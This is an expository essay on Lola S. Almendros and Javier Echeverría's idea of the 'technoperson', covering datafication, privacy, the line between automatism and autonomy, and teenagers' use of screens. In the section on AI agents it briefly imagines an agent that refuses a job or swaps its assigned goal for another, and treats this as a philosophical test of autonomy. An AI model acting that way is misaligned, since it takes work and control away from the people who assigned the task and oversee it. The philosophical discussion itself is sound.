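# Lola S. Almendros on artificial intelligence, algorithms and the technoperson

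## Who Almendros is and what a technoperson is

Lola S. Almendros is a Spanish philosopher who writes about information technology and how it affects people's identity, freedom and politics. She wrote her main book, *Tecnopersonas. Cómo las tecnologías nos transforman* ("Technopersons: How Technologies Transform Us"), with Javier Echeverría, a Basque philosopher and mathematician. Trea published it in 2020. A technoperson is a human, a machine or a fictional character whose actions or existence depend to some degree on computerised technology. Examples include a humanoid robot, a cartoon character, and a woman who banks, works and keeps up with her friends through her phone.

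Lola S. Almendros's full name is María Dolores Sánchez Almendros. She received her doctorate from the University of Salamanca on 11 November 2021 with a thesis on privacy. The Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) lists it as an international doctorate with an extraordinary doctoral prize. She had been a doctoral researcher at CSIC's Institute of Philosophy. An author page from that period, Vernon Press' *Lola S. Almendros*, lists her subjects as the "ideology of transparency", privacy on social networks, and the room that digital settings leave for democratic and feminist politics. Her most recent biography, published with her magazine article on teenagers and technology, *Tecnoadolescentes* (2025), describes her as a postdoctoral researcher at Salamanca, with research stays in the Basque Country, Argentina and Uruguay. It gives no dates for her posts, so Salamanca is the best answer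 for her affiliation in spring 2025 and only a likely one for today.

The dates help in working out who thought of what. Almendros had not finished her doctorate when the book came out, and the notice for its online launch, Red Española de Filosofía's *WebinarsLANAU* (2020), lists her as a researcher at the CSIC institute. Echeverría had been publishing on digital society since the 1990s. The Argentine philosopher Cristina Ambrosini named only him in the title of her review of the joint book, *Javier Echeverría’s Perspective* (Ambrosini, 2023). She treats the book as the latest stage of a project that includes his earlier work on technoscience, meaning research in which science, engineering, business and politics have grown together.

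Almendros's own list of works is shorter and includes the thesis, the article on teenagers and a 2020 chapter, in a feminist collection from Buenos Aires, whose title describes technopersons as "alienated subjects". She and Echeverría also wrote a 2020 journal article on states and political resistance. The book has an Argentine edition (Grama, 2023), with a foreword by the psychoanalyst Vilma Coccoz, and a second edition with a new prologue by José Tono Martínez.

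### Two routes, one of them postponed

The idea of the technoperson was Echeverría's before it was a joint one. In a conference paper, Echeverría Ezponda (2017), in *Tecnociencias e innovaciones*, described two ways of making technopersons. One is to equip existing people with technology. The other is to give machines and robots capacities like those of humans, and then to improve on them. This second route is artificial intelligence, and in the very sentence that names it he announces that he will not deal with it there. (He does reject the transhumanist prediction that AI will help to produce a new human species. He regards it as a plan of action passing for a forecast.)

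The 2017 account is about people, and it starts from prostheses and other devices that extend what a body can do. Industrial machines such as cars and aeroplanes extended movement. Information and communication technologies extend the mental capacities of expression, communication and memory. People who use them acquire what Echeverría calls techno-masks, drawing on the etymology of *persona*, which meant a mask. A profile photograph, an avatar in a video game and a credit card number are all techno-masks. They give their owner a third identity, in addition to the bodily and civic ones.

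### The third environment and its owners

Behind the third identity stands a claim about space. Echeverría holds that digital technologies have opened a new place for social life, which he calls the third environment, after nature and the city. The legal scholar Teruel Lozano quotes his description of it as a new space for interaction among human beings in which part of economic production can take place and in which, inevitably, the problem of power arises too. The 2017 paper sets the three environments side by side:

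| | First environment | Second environment | Third environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it is | The biosphere | Cities and states | The digital and electronic world |
| Who lives there | Natural persons (bodies) | Legal persons (citizens) | Technopersons |
| How they communicate | Speech | Writing | Languages that run on computer code |
| Where memory is kept | The brain | Books, archives, libraries | Databases and digital repositories |

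"Legal person" has a broader meaning here than in everyday English, where it tends to mean a company. Echeverría applies it to anyone with a civil identity, including individual citizens. He also warns that the columns are an analytical device, since a person lives in all three environments at once. The third environment lies over the other two much as cities lie over the countryside. It includes the internet, but also cash machines, company intranets, and military and police databases, and most of it is closed to ordinary users.

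In *Tecno-Estados, infoesfera y tecnopolítica*, Echeverría and Almendros (2020) connect the third environment with the infosphere, the philosopher Luciano Floridi's name for the whole environment of informational entities and their relations. In their view, the infosphere grew out of the third environment and now changes relations and power in the other two. On that view, people can't escape its effects by logging off, because tax offices and election campaigns already run on information.

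The companies that own and run this space are the lords of the air, a name from Echeverría's 1999 book *Los señores del aire*. In the 2017 paper he lists Google, Apple, Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and Amazon. He compares them with feudal lords because a person who signs up for a service and clicks "Accept" becomes a technoperson in the company's domain and must follow rules that the owner wrote and no parliament voted on. The network's administrators can watch what users do and expel them without a trial. On this account, Google and the others are themselves collective technopersons, and the domains carry their names.

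The feudal comparison describes rule-making and expulsion well, but it describes leaving less well. A medieval peasant had one lord and could seldom leave, whereas a user may have accounts with a dozen companies and can close any of them, though what the user loses by doing so depends mostly on who else stays. This difference doesn't defeat Echeverría's argument, which depends only on the point that private owners make binding rules without any democratic process.

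### The three types

In the joint book Echeverría and Almendros turn the two routes into three types.

The first type consists of human beings who "depend radically on technologies to live", so that many of their everyday actions go through computerised systems. The second type has no organic body. It consists of robots and software that simulate and strengthen human mental functions. Honda's walking robot ASIMO and the small humanoid NAO are examples. The third type includes characters from literature, film, cartoons and video games who serve as imaginary icons for the other two, such as the Transformers and Johnny 5, the friendly robot of the film *Short Circuit*. It also includes the characters that influencers and streamers construct for their audiences.

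The second type covers what Echeverría had postponed in 2017. The second edition's table of contents, available from the bookseller Marcial Pons, lists sections on robots as technopersons, patented robots, and robots and harm.

The types overlap. Suppose a man in Valencia makes his living by streaming video games. A platform collects his subscriptions and hosts the chat where he talks to most of his friends, so without an account he would lose his income and much of his social life. That makes him a technoperson of the first type. On screen he plays a character with a stage name and a costume, louder and ruder than he is at home, and his younger viewers imitate the character rather than the man. The character is a technoperson of the third type. The man also runs a program that greets newcomers in the chat in his manner and answers their questions while he sleeps, and this program is of the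 second type. A viewer who messages him may be dealing with any of the three, or with a mixture that even he could not easily separate.

The same case shows why being a technoperson comes in degrees. His mother, who watches on a tablet and otherwise pays in cash, depends on computerised systems too, but much less. Echeverría and Almendros treat the difference between mother and son as one of degree, which is surely right for humans. In her solo article on teenagers, Almendros likewise argues that technology shapes everyone's way of life, but that of adolescents more sharply. The definitions don't include a scale, though. We could measure how much of what someone does goes through computers, or how badly they would cope without them, and the two can give different results. An office worker who spends all day at a screen scores high on the first measure, while somebody with a networked pacemaker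 may score low on the first and very high on the second.

If the platform closes the streamer's account, he loses his username, audience and character. He is unaffected as a natural person. As a legal person, he keeps his name, nationality and passport number, because the state issued them and a company cannot take them away. Echeverría Ezponda likewise says that states assign a civil identity, while network owners assign the addresses, usernames and passwords that people need to act in the third environment. He adds that one human can support many technopersons, so there are more technopersons than people. He also says that a technoperson's actions, which the network stores as data, are what matter about it, and that it can outlast the human behind it. The streamer's recordings, for example, can go on drawing viewers after he dies.

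### Does the category explain anything?

The best reason to group a phone user, a robot and a cartoon character under the single word "technoperson" is that an owner of technology, very often a company, can alter or switch off each of them without asking permission. The platform can do this to the phone user's account, whoever controls the software can do it to the robot, and whoever holds the rights or hosts the files can do it to the character. The older categories of natural and legal person do not pick out this shared feature. It also explains why Echeverría and Almendros put the lords of the air so near the centre of the book.

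However, the feature is political, and the category is of little use outside politics. It doesn't explain why a robot moves as it does or why children love a cartoon. Even within politics, the three members are unequal, because only the phone user has anything to lose when the owner shuts the system down.

The third type fits the definition worst, because a character in a printed novel can serve as an icon for robots without depending on a computer. In the book, historical figures and fictional characters also count as technopersons once someone has digitised them. This solves the problem, but it makes nearly every well-known character a technoperson. Ambrosini reports that, in an appendix, Echeverría and Almendros also count the virus behind COVID-19 as a technoperson, because it spread through networks as information and emotion as well as through bodies. They argue that technopersons differ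 in what they do and in the values at stake, and share no underlying nature. This position is coherent, but if a virus can be a technoperson, the "person" in the term means very little.

The term "technoperson" also has two senses when applied to humans. In the 2017 paper, the technoperson is the mask, meaning an account with its trail of data, and a person has several. In the book's first type, the technoperson is the human being who wears the mask. The two cannot have the same properties. Echeverría wrote in 2017 that technopersons in general are neither conscious of themselves nor autonomous, since others can operate them from a distance. This is true of a profile but not of the person who opened it. (In the book, technopersons have "heteroconsciousness" where persons have self-consciousness.) Both senses appear in a review of the 2023 edition by the Argentine philosopher María Cristina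 Di Gregori (2024). She first describes technopersons as natural or legal persons whose identity and dealings are partly constituted by computerised systems, and a few lines later as mere systems of data that algorithms build from a user's traces.

In her solo work, Almendros uses "technoperson" only for the human being. She writes that the conversion of our lives into information makes *us* technopersons, and that technopersons feel like strangers in their own world, comfortable but disoriented. A data file cannot have these feelings. In the joint work, the word can mean either the person or the data about them, so it helps to check which is meant each time it appears.

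### Why so many new words

"Technoperson" is one of many terms with the prefix "techno-". The contents pages alone include technonames, technogazes, technogenes, technobodies, technocrowds, technodeaths and technorobots.

This is deliberate. In 2017 Echeverría Ezponda proposed adding *tecno-* to the ordinary prefixes, first in Spanish and then in other languages, hoping the new words would pass into common speech. In their joint book, Echeverría and Almendros give a fuller reason, which Di Gregori sums up as conceptual engineering, or making concepts for a purpose. They argue that technology has changed daily life faster than everyday language has registered it, and that people find it hard to question what they have no name for. They add that languages carry values, so a new word can lead people to reconsider their judgements. They say they want above all to provoke discussion, and they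 cheerfully admit to overusing the prefix.

The prefix "techno-" is meant to mark which changes are fundamental, and that is a good reason to use it for some of the words. "Technogene" is useful. Echeverría uses it for the computerised sequence of a stretch of DNA, as opposed to the DNA in the cell, and he points out that technogenes, unlike genes, can be patented. A lot of money therefore depends on not confusing the two. "Technoperson" is useful too, at least for humans and their masks, because neither "citizen" nor "user" covers somebody whose livelihood depends on an identity that a company issued. It is harder to see what "techno-thought", another of Echeverría's coinages, adds to "post" or "message". If every noun can take the prefix, it no longer marks which changes are fundamental.

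At least one other writer has taken up the term. In an article on the politics of the pandemic, Marín-Casanova, a philosopher at the University of Seville, writes of a power that uses "techno-persons" to control life offline, and he specifies that they are neither individuals nor political subjects. His usage leaves out the human being whom Almendros has in mind when she uses the word.

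## How a life becomes data and data become an identity

In her article on teenagers, Almendros uses a smartwatch to illustrate how someone becomes a technoperson. The watch turns its wearer's heart rate, calories burned, incoming calls and messages, and diary into data. She then invites readers to go through all the apps, platforms and devices they use and ask which part of their lives remains outside. She clearly expects the answer "none". That is too strong, since a watch does not record its wearer's private opinions, but these technologies record enough of a person's life to support her point.

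The watch illustrates datafication, the part of informatisation that turns life into data. Informatisation also includes the use of that data by people and companies to make decisions. Almendros says little about this in the article. The account of the later steps comes mostly from her work with Echeverría and from a writer who has built on that work.

### From the terms of use to the profile

Suppose a nurse called Elena buys a smartwatch. To use most of its features, she has to accept the terms of use. Sánchez Arrieta (2025), in *Configuraciones tecnocientíficas en la construcción de sujetos*, treats this acceptance as the point at which people explicitly authorise their own subjection. In his view, they agree that all the data on their activity will belong to the company. "Belong" is too strong for Europe, where the law lets Elena ask for a copy of her data and in many cases have it erased.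 But the company still controls the data from day to day, which is enough for his argument.

Elena's consent is limited in any case. She can't negotiate the terms, and if her colleagues arrange their shifts through an app, refusing its terms puts her at a disadvantage. Echeverría and Almendros similarly argue that social networks encourage people to act, but only under contractual conditions that the owners impose. Elena also can't know what she is agreeing to, because the uses that matter most depend on combinations of data that don't yet exist when she clicks.

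Next, the watch records Elena's pulse. At 9.40 one morning it rises from 70 to 110 and stays there for six minutes. The watch stores the numbers and the time but not the reason for the rise.

The company then stores her records on its servers and combines them. Her diary shows a meeting with her supervisor at 9.45, and her messages show that she wrote to her sister straight afterwards. Together the records suggest that Elena dreads her supervisor, although none of them contains that information. After a few weeks of this, a program might classify her as under stress at work. It might also be wrong, because she may only dread climbing the stairs to her supervisor's fourth-floor office while the lift is broken.

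Finally, others act on the profile. An advertiser who wants to reach stressed people pays to show Elena a sleeping aid. Echeverría and Almendros think this reverses the usual order of commerce, because the seller studies the customer to work out what to sell instead of starting with a product and looking for buyers. Sánchez Arrieta adds an argument from Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar known for her work on "surveillance capitalism", the business of collecting human experience as data to predict and steer behaviour. Zuboff argues that companies get their most predictive data by intervening. A company can more easily predict that Elena will buy the sleeping aid if it also nudges her towards it. Her purchase then becomes a new record in her profile.

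The two accounts differ on Elena's role in this trade. Echeverría and Almendros consider people on social networks producers and consumers, rather than citizens or even users. Zuboff calls users the source of the raw material, not workers, since nobody pays them and they don't operate the means of production. Her description suits the watch better, because Elena isn't making anything when her heart beats. "Producer" suits someone who streams video games for a living.

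### Why a new medium would change who someone is

Almendros moves from this account of a business to identity by starting with Aristotle's view that people are social beings. From this she argues that people form their identities through what they do and through their relations with other people and the world around them. Because information technologies are now part of those relations, they bring new ways of forming an identity, by which she means new beliefs, abilities, practices, values and possibilities.

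Sánchez Arrieta draws on the Mexican philosopher León Olivé, whose view supports this premise. Olivé held that how others see and treat people is part of what makes them who they are, and that a radical change of culture could in some cases change a person's identity.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone, because the medium of a relation can change without changing anything else, as may happen when two sisters switch from letters to phone calls. Almendros also needs to show that the medium affects what people do in it. Her case is plausible for social networks, which she argues push people to share the pleasant parts of their lives and reject the difficult ones. In their 2020 article, Echeverría and Almendros add that networks make identities more alike while appearing to give individuality its fullest expression. They offer no measurements, but the profile boxes that all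 users of a network fill in illustrate the claim.

Almendros's smartwatch example is weaker on this point. A pulse is not a relation, and recording it does not change Elena. The recording begins to matter to her identity when somebody uses it, such as an advertiser, an insurer, or Elena herself, if she looks at the charts every morning and comes to think of herself as a bad sleeper.

### The digital watch and the smartwatch

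The article on teenagers also mentions an ordinary digital watch. Almendros lists it with the DVD player, the mobile phone and the Walkman as devices that added to people's ways of relating to things and to one another without radically changing them. The contrast between the two watches helps explain the distinction Echeverría and Almendros drew in 2020 between a computational turn and an informational turn.

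Technical progress defines the computational turn, which brought digital devices into everyday life. A digital watch, for example, keeps better time than a wind-up one, but its maker learns nothing about the wearer. Echeverría and Almendros call this turn conservative because people could still easily tell the digital from the analogue and online from offline, and the idea of a subject with a mind, legal standing and moral responsibility survived intact.

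Economic and social change defines the informational turn, the one they call disruptive. They argue that people already exploited the measurable features of information during the computational period. Information has since acquired a qualitative value, which companies have also found ways to measure and exploit. In Elena's case, the measurable feature is the pulse reading, and the qualitative value is what the reading suggests about her working life, which a company can sell.

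They also say that the computational turn created new kinds of practices and relations, whereas the informational turn redefines practices and relations themselves. Email, for example, gave friends another way to write to each other, while a social network defines what counts as a "friend", shows how many each user has and determines whose news appears first.

Profiles are much older than smartphones. Credit bureaus and mail-order firms kept files on customers for most of the twentieth century, first on paper, and used them to refuse loans or send catalogues. Acting on a profile therefore can't be what separates the two turns, but reach might be. A credit bureau in 1960 could find out whether a man paid his debts, but it had no access to his pulse, his diary or his messages to his sister, and it couldn't adjust what he read that evening. That difference is large, though it looks more like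 one of degree than the break that "disruptive" suggests.

### Heteroconsciousness

In the first part of their joint book, Echeverría and Almendros trace the history of the idea of a person. They identify self-consciousness as the basic trait of a person for modern philosophers such as Descartes, Locke and Kant. Locke held that a person is a thinking being that can consider itself the same self at different times and places, and that its identity reaches back as far as its consciousness of its past actions. Kant held that the thought "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations, or they would not be that person's at all. Both philosophers place the link between a person's experiences inside the person.

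Technopersons, by contrast, are above all heteroconscious. The prefix means "other", so the term probably means that someone other than the technoperson is aware of what it is and does. According to the contents listed by Marcial Pons, the second edition has a chapter on "evil technogeniuses" that applies Descartes's method of doubt to reading through technology. Sánchez Arrieta quotes a passage from the book that reverses Descartes: "We do not think, but rather we are thought." Di Gregori (2024) likewise reports that technopersons operate on users without their awareness and independently of their will.

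"Consciousness" may be the wrong word, since a database is not conscious of Elena and quite possibly no employee has ever looked at her file. Others do have a record of her and the power to use it. The correction doesn't undermine the idea, because most of its consequences depend on who holds the record.

Elena sent a rude message in 2014 and has since forgotten it. On Locke's view, an act she can't bring back to consciousness does not belong to the same person, a result that he accepted and many of his readers have found absurd. The platform's record doesn't depend on her memory, and an employer who finds the message will attribute it to her. The record also omits a walk she took without her phone, though she remembers that day as the best of that year. If her memory and the log disagree about where she was on a given evening, an insurer will probably believe the log.

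A company that holds the record can also join its parts. According to the joint book, persons have a supposed unity based on consciousness, while technopersons are plural because people can easily change their names and platforms. Sánchez Arrieta gives the example of someone who shows treasured moments and luxuries on Instagram and a professional face on LinkedIn. The user sees two identities, but a company that can match the phone number behind them can treat them as one. In Kant's account, the thinking subject unites its own experiences, whereas here a database operation joins the identities without the person performing or seeing it.

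### Privacy and the doctoral thesis

CSIC lists Almendros's doctoral thesis under the title *El problema de la privacidad en el giro informacional* ("The Problem of Privacy in the Informational Turn"). The subtitle describes the thesis as an analysis of "subjectivation" as a techno-political process. The term is associated with Michel Foucault and refers to how someone becomes a particular kind of subject. The CSIC list has no abstract, and the title alone is not enough to reconstruct her argument. She does make arguments about privacy in her published articles, and the argument in the joint article differs from the one in the solo article.

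Echeverría and Almendros argue that people expose private information, knowingly or not, whenever they deal with one another through a commercial information service. Companies make money from this information by using it to improve their marketing and advertising, which influence behaviour. The exposure therefore makes people easier to manipulate, and in that sense less free, so the economic value of information produces a political "disvalue". On this argument, Elena can lose freedom even if she has nothing to hide.

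The step from influence to lost freedom is weak. An advertisement that tells Elena about a cheaper mortgage influences her without making her less free. Someone can also be easy to manipulate without being manipulated. Echeverría and Almendros could answer with the republican idea of freedom, defended by the philosopher Philip Pettit, that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. Their argument seems to need an idea like this.

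Almendros's solo article focuses more on what people come to want. She argues that social networks encourage the overexposure of intimate life, which unsettles the value young people place on privacy and their capacity to cope with failure. It also makes them readier to accept a loss of liberties and adds to their mental health problems. She cites a World Health Organization fact sheet on adolescent mental health, which isn't enough on its own to support such a broad causal claim. If she is right about the change in values, though, it is a harder problem than the one in the joint article, because teenagers who see nothing in privacy worth keeping will accept the terms of use willingly and have little reason to support a law against them, as someone who resented the terms might.

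### Does a profile make an identity or describe one?

We can test this by asking whether the record could be wrong. If the watch shows 110 and Elena's heart is beating at 70, the watch is wrong, so the record only describes her. Once the platform has assigned her a username, however, the record of it can't be wrong, because the record itself creates that identity. The category "under stress at work" falls between the two. It begins as a description and may be false, given the broken lift. But if an insurer raises her premium because of it, the worry about money may well make it true.

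Sánchez Arrieta defends the stronger view that technopersons are narratives made of data that companies store and own. He adopts the philosopher David DeGrazia's distinction between numerical identity, which is what makes someone the same person over time, and narrative identity, which concerns who someone is and where their life is going.

A profile contributes nothing to numerical identity. Elena would survive the deletion of every file about her, and Di Gregori says that persons go on existing when technopersons overlie them. The claim about narrative identity is more promising, but a file is not yet a story, because data such as pulse readings come in order without having a point. DeGrazia's sample questions, such as "Who shall I become?", are also ones people ask about themselves. Elena can't draw on a profile she has never seen to answer them, although it can limit the answers open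 to her by determining which job advertisements she sees.

The old comparison with masks has the same problem. In a passage from their joint book that Sánchez Arrieta quotes, Echeverría and Almendros say that people know how to change their masks and even take them off. Elena can change or remove her Instagram photograph, but not a profile that a company has compiled about her, because the company controls it. Sánchez Arrieta treats the photograph and the compiled data as the same sort of thing, and then warns of a cataclysm for subjectivity. His examples support a milder claim, that companies fully control some of the identities people use and influence how others treat those people.

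The joint article supports the milder reading too. Echeverría and Almendros argue, against Floridi, that the world can work through information without being made of it. They also argue that we have to operate through information but are not information ourselves. If that is right, companies do not turn Elena into data by treating her as data.

Sánchez Arrieta proposes the cyborg as a way out. Donna Haraway had made this hybrid of machine and organism into a feminist symbol of liberation. He wants people to take over the technologies so that their information is valuable to them and not to a company. Echeverría and Almendros had already written that little remained of the cyborg as a symbol of liberation, and that the metaphors behind it don't capture the reach of the informational turn. The smartwatch example partly supports their view. Elena could install free software on her watch and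 keep her pulse readings on a computer at home, but her messages to her sister would still be on her sister's phone and on the servers of whatever service her sister uses.

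## Artificial intelligence, algorithms and the loss of autonomy

Echeverría and Almendros think that informatisation threatens freedom both by giving companies control of people's data and by changing how people understand machines and, as a result, themselves. Their argument about this second threat depends on a distinction between automatism and autonomy. Something is automatic if it runs without anyone intervening, and autonomous if it governs itself. A dishwasher is automatic, while a woman who decides to leave her job and become a carpenter is autonomous, even if she needs help with all the paperwork.

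In their 2020 article, Echeverría and Almendros make the argument in a single dense paragraph. It has four steps:

1. Things now act in ways that used to require a person, and they do so automatically. People tend to conclude that these things are autonomous.
2. The automatic behaviour of things becomes the norm for behaviour in general.
3. By that norm, people come to think of human behaviour as automatic too.
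4. People therefore personify things and treat one another as things.

They add that informatising human practices also automates them, which puts people's autonomy at risk. This claim differs from the third step, which concerns only what people believe. A chess player can still choose his own moves even if his opponent considers him a machine.

Suppose Marta answers complaints for an electricity company. For years she handles each call as she sees fit. Then the company installs software that classifies the call, gives her sentences to read out and times her pauses. A year later her manager compares her with a chatbot on cost per call, and the comparison is fair because the two now do much the same work. The company calls the chatbot Lucía and has it apologise to customers in the first person, while its monthly figures list Marta as operator 114.

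Both halves of the fourth step occur in this office, but one can occur without the other. Dog owners, for example, personify their dogs without thinking any less of their neighbours. In Marta's case, the manager connected the two halves by deciding to measure her and the chatbot by the same standard. Meanwhile, customers get their refunds sooner than before and have no reason to complain. Echeverría and Almendros consider this part of the danger, because the harm is easy to overlook when the system works.

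### Made algorithmic, not found to be so

Echeverría and Almendros argue that people have informatised their actions, decisions and practices, and in doing so have also informatised the ways they can understand the world and act in it. They do not think anyone has discovered that nature is algorithmic. They would therefore disagree if the manager said that the chatbot's success proves complaint calls followed an algorithm all along.

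This describes Marta's office well. The chatbot can do her job partly because the company first reduced the job to a script, so its success is evidence about the script but little evidence about human conversation.

Echeverría and Almendros argue against Floridi, who treats information as the basic structure of reality. They deny that a world that works through information must be made of it. They also object that if everything is information, then information can be anything, so it doesn't explain much.

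The article's explanation works for human practices, but it doesn't cover every success of computing. Computers forecast storms quite well, although nobody has informatised the atmosphere. Their success doesn't show that storms are themselves algorithmic. The article also doesn't prove that nature *isn't* algorithmic, but it doesn't need to for its political purpose, because if people made call-centre work algorithmic, we can ask who did it and who gained.

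This doesn't require computers either. Around 1900 the American engineer Frederick Taylor timed factory workers and prescribed their movements using only a stopwatch and the authority to give orders. His example supports the view that people make practices algorithmic, but weakens the suggestion that information technology is what puts human autonomy at risk.

### Do people take automatic things for persons?

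The first step is a claim about psychology, and Echeverría and Almendros offer no evidence for it. Kovacic and Navarro (2021) offer some in *Tecno-especies*, an article on robots that builds on Echeverría's work but doesn't cite Almendros. They retell the story of a US Army colonel who was testing a robot designed to clear landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg with each mine. The colonel could not bear to watch it drag itself along, burnt and torn, to finish the job.

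The colonel did personify the robot, but its automatism can hardly be the whole reason, since dishwashers are automatic too and nobody pities them. This robot had legs, and it crawled. Kovacic and Navarro write that people believe they can see something human in a robot built to care for patients, whereas the computing through which companies exercise technopower doesn't look human. For this reason, among others, they separate the debate about whether robots are moral agents from the debate about the autonomy of technopersons, by which they mean people's digital traces. If they are right, the first step misses an important case. People may feel for a limping robot and give no thought to the program that refused them a loan, although the program matters far more to them.

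Kovacic and Navarro also discuss a case in which the move from calling a machine "automatic" to calling it a "person" nearly entered the law. In 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics, one paragraph of which proposed that, in the long run, the most complex autonomous robots could count as "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. It suggested applying this status where robots make autonomous decisions. In the vote, 285 members opposed the paragraph, and more than two hundred experts later protested in an open letter to the president of the European Commission.

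According to Kovacic and Navarro, insurance companies had lobbied for the idea. When a robot injures someone, it can be hard to tell whether the manufacturer, the software supplier or the user should pay, and an electronic person would be a convenient defendant. If they did lobby for it, confusion about autonomy was not the main cause, because some of the people involved had a financial reason to call the robot autonomous. This is hard to reconcile with the first step, which describes a mistake, but it fits Echeverría and Almendros's wider view that the question is political. They point out that devices and algorithms that operate alone still belong to somebody.

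### Agents that work for days

Echeverría and Almendros discuss artificial intelligence only briefly in their 2020 article, which describes the state of research at the end of 2018. They list deep learning and neural networks among the innovations that are changing society more deeply than earlier information technologies did. Near the end, they include machine learning and the algorithms that give things "intelligence" (their quotation marks) among the mechanisms that critics of the big technology companies should study.

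As of 2026, AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks using other software, can finish long jobs without help. Echeverría and Almendros were not writing about such systems, so applying their argument to agents tests the argument but does not show what Almendros thinks of agents.

A hotel chain might ask an agent on Friday evening to move its booking system to a new database. The agent reads the old code, decides on an order of work, drops an approach that fails, writes tests and finishes on Sunday. Nobody wrote these steps down in advance. The agent is automatic in the sense that it runs without intervention, but unlike a dishwasher, it also chooses its means. A simple contrast between automatism and autonomy leaves out such intermediate cases.

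This does not mean that the agent governs itself. The hotel chain set the goal, the developer's training shaped how the agent trades speed against caution, and either company can stop it. The article does not define autonomy. It comes closest in a passage on the modern state, where Echeverría and Almendros connect sovereignty with the capacity to choose, decide and act, and equate that capacity with control. The agent makes choices within the job but does not control whether the job exists. Echeverría and Almendros would probably give anyone who called it autonomous the same answer they give Floridi. He describes "informational organisms" that share their world with natural and artificial agents that process information "autonomously". They reply that the word has lost nearly all of its modern liberal meaning there and really refers to automatism.

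More hours of unsupervised work would not change this. The length of time an agent can work alone indicates how reliable it is and how far its owner trusts it, not whether it governs itself. A prisoner left alone for a week to sew mailbags has no more say over his life than one whom the guards check every hour, and a surgeon may be fully autonomous while three colleagues watch her every movement.

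An agent that refused the job, or replaced the goal with another, would be a harder case. Human refusals are products of upbringing, so tracing the agent's refusal to its training would not be enough to show that it lacks autonomy. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them. By that standard, whether a machine is autonomous is partly an empirical question. We would want to know whether it revises its aims for reasons and keeps to the new ones, or returns to the old ones when the request is worded slightly differently.

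Echeverría and Almendros are right that a machine isn't autonomous just because it runs on its own, but they don't say what would be enough for autonomy. Their argument therefore removes one bad reason for believing in autonomous machines without showing that such machines are impossible.

### The interface argument

In her solo article on teenagers, Almendros examines the loss of autonomy from the user's perspective. She describes a common scene in which a baby operates a smartphone while adults watch, surprised and often proud. She thinks the adults should be worried, because the device is at a baby's level.

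Almendros argues that easy interfaces reduce people's need to understand the technologies they use, and that anyone who doesn't understand a technology will always depend on what others design for them. Citing the philosopher Yuk Hui, she says that technological autonomy is not viable today. She adds that these technologies define people's way of life, so people do more than use them. She concludes that the lack of technological autonomy inevitably becomes a lack of personal autonomy.

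For the claim about interfaces she refers readers to her 2020 chapter, "Tecnopersonas: sujetos alienados", so the idea goes back at least that far. The title calls technopersons "alienated subjects", and the joint article by Echeverría and Almendros from the same year similarly calls people's symbiosis with the infosphere a form of alienation. The title and this one reference are not enough to reconstruct the chapter's argument.

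The problem with the interface argument is that people rely on many things they don't understand without losing any personal autonomy. A man can take antibiotics without knowing how they kill bacteria, and a woman on the tenth floor probably can't explain how her lift's brakes work. A phone with an easy interface can also make someone more independent. A blind man whose phone reads his letters aloud no longer has to ask a neighbour to do it, though he may know nothing about the technology.

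Understanding how a technology works doesn't end a person's dependence on it either. A software engineer may know exactly how a messaging app stores and sorts messages, but if her daughter's school sends all its notices through that app, she has to use it like every other parent.

So ignorance can't be what separates the app from the lift. The relation between designer and user is a better candidate. Inspectors test lifts, and the manufacturer gains nothing when residents use them more. A social network gains when its users stay longer, and outsiders have much less chance to examine how it keeps them there. Almendros could make this argument, since she also writes that young people were born into a world whose power relations blur the economic, the political and the technological. An easy interface then matters because it can hide a choice. If an app shares its user's location by default,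 leaving the setting alone takes no effort, and many people will never learn that it exists. Understanding the app helps them notice the setting. Whether they have an alternative to the app is a separate problem, so "inevitably" is too strong.

### Teenagers, tablets and the evidence

Almendros thinks the problem is most acute for those she calls technoadolescents. They live with these technologies more naturally than their parents do, but she says they have reached a kind of dead end, in which the beliefs, values and experience of earlier generations seem useless to them. Without a past from which to think about the present, they struggle to imagine a future. She links this to the high levels of uncertainty, anxiety and depression among the young, particularly since the pandemic.

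Almendros thinks adults are little help to young people. They are less familiar with the interfaces, so they admire young people's superficial skills and can't supervise or advise them. As a sign of this, she mentions how early children gain access to pornography.

Almendros argues that children need physical contact with their surroundings to develop mentally, and that technological tools in education have harmed this development. Understanding causality, for example, depends on thinking of space and time in linear terms, which is hard to learn without handling things. When pupils diagram causes and effects with pencil and paper, they place ideas in a physical space, which she says exercises photographic memory and makes the ideas easier to recall and connect later. She calls the spread of tablets in schools a plague, arguing that tablets hinder the cognitive development of children and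 adolescents by detaching them from what they are, "a body with a brain, not a brain in a body". Di Gregori quotes a similar warning from the joint book about screens and their software stamping the minds of very young children.

Almendros cites two studies to support the claim that physical interaction has suffered, but gives no figures from either. Arabiat and colleagues conducted a systematic review of interactive technology and child development, and Daud and colleagues conducted a case-control study of touch-screen use and hand skills in preschool children.

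Neither design easily supports a general causal claim. A case-control study compares groups of children who already differ, and researchers don't randomly assign tablets to them. If children who use touch screens a lot are clumsier with their hands, the screens may be responsible. But their parents may also give them fewer crayons, or clumsy children may prefer screens because drawing frustrates them. A systematic review selects studies by a fixed procedure, which protects against picking only the convenient ones, but it can't separate these explanations if the studies themselves don't.

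The evidence also fits her argument poorly in age and subject. Hand skills at four are relevant to her point about physical interaction, but they have little bearing on whether using a tablet at fourteen weakens a pupil's grasp of causality, which most pupils acquire long before then. She cites nothing for the passage on diagrams, handwriting and memory, which is central to her case against tablets. Her bibliography includes a study of adolescents by García Jiménez and colleagues, but she uses it for a claim about how social platforms affect perception and attention.

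Almendros's explanation also blames the tablet for what may be an effect of how schools use it. A pupil with a stylus can draw the same diagram on a tablet, placing the ideas in space and forming the letters by hand. If the benefit comes from drawing and handwriting, schools should worry about typing and multiple-choice apps, and a tablet with a pen might do little harm. Almendros needs a different argument if the benefit comes from paper itself, perhaps that a sheet keeps everything in one place at a fixed size while a screen scrolls.

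### Generative AI and ordinary understanding

Almendros is more optimistic about AI than about interfaces. She writes that people can understand technologies well enough without much difficulty, including the newest ones, such as generative AI. She says they need more explanation from academics and journalists, and that the informational ecosystem itself provides the tools for it. The joint article was more critical of that ecosystem and held that resistance had to come from outside the "clouds" of the big companies and be directed against them.

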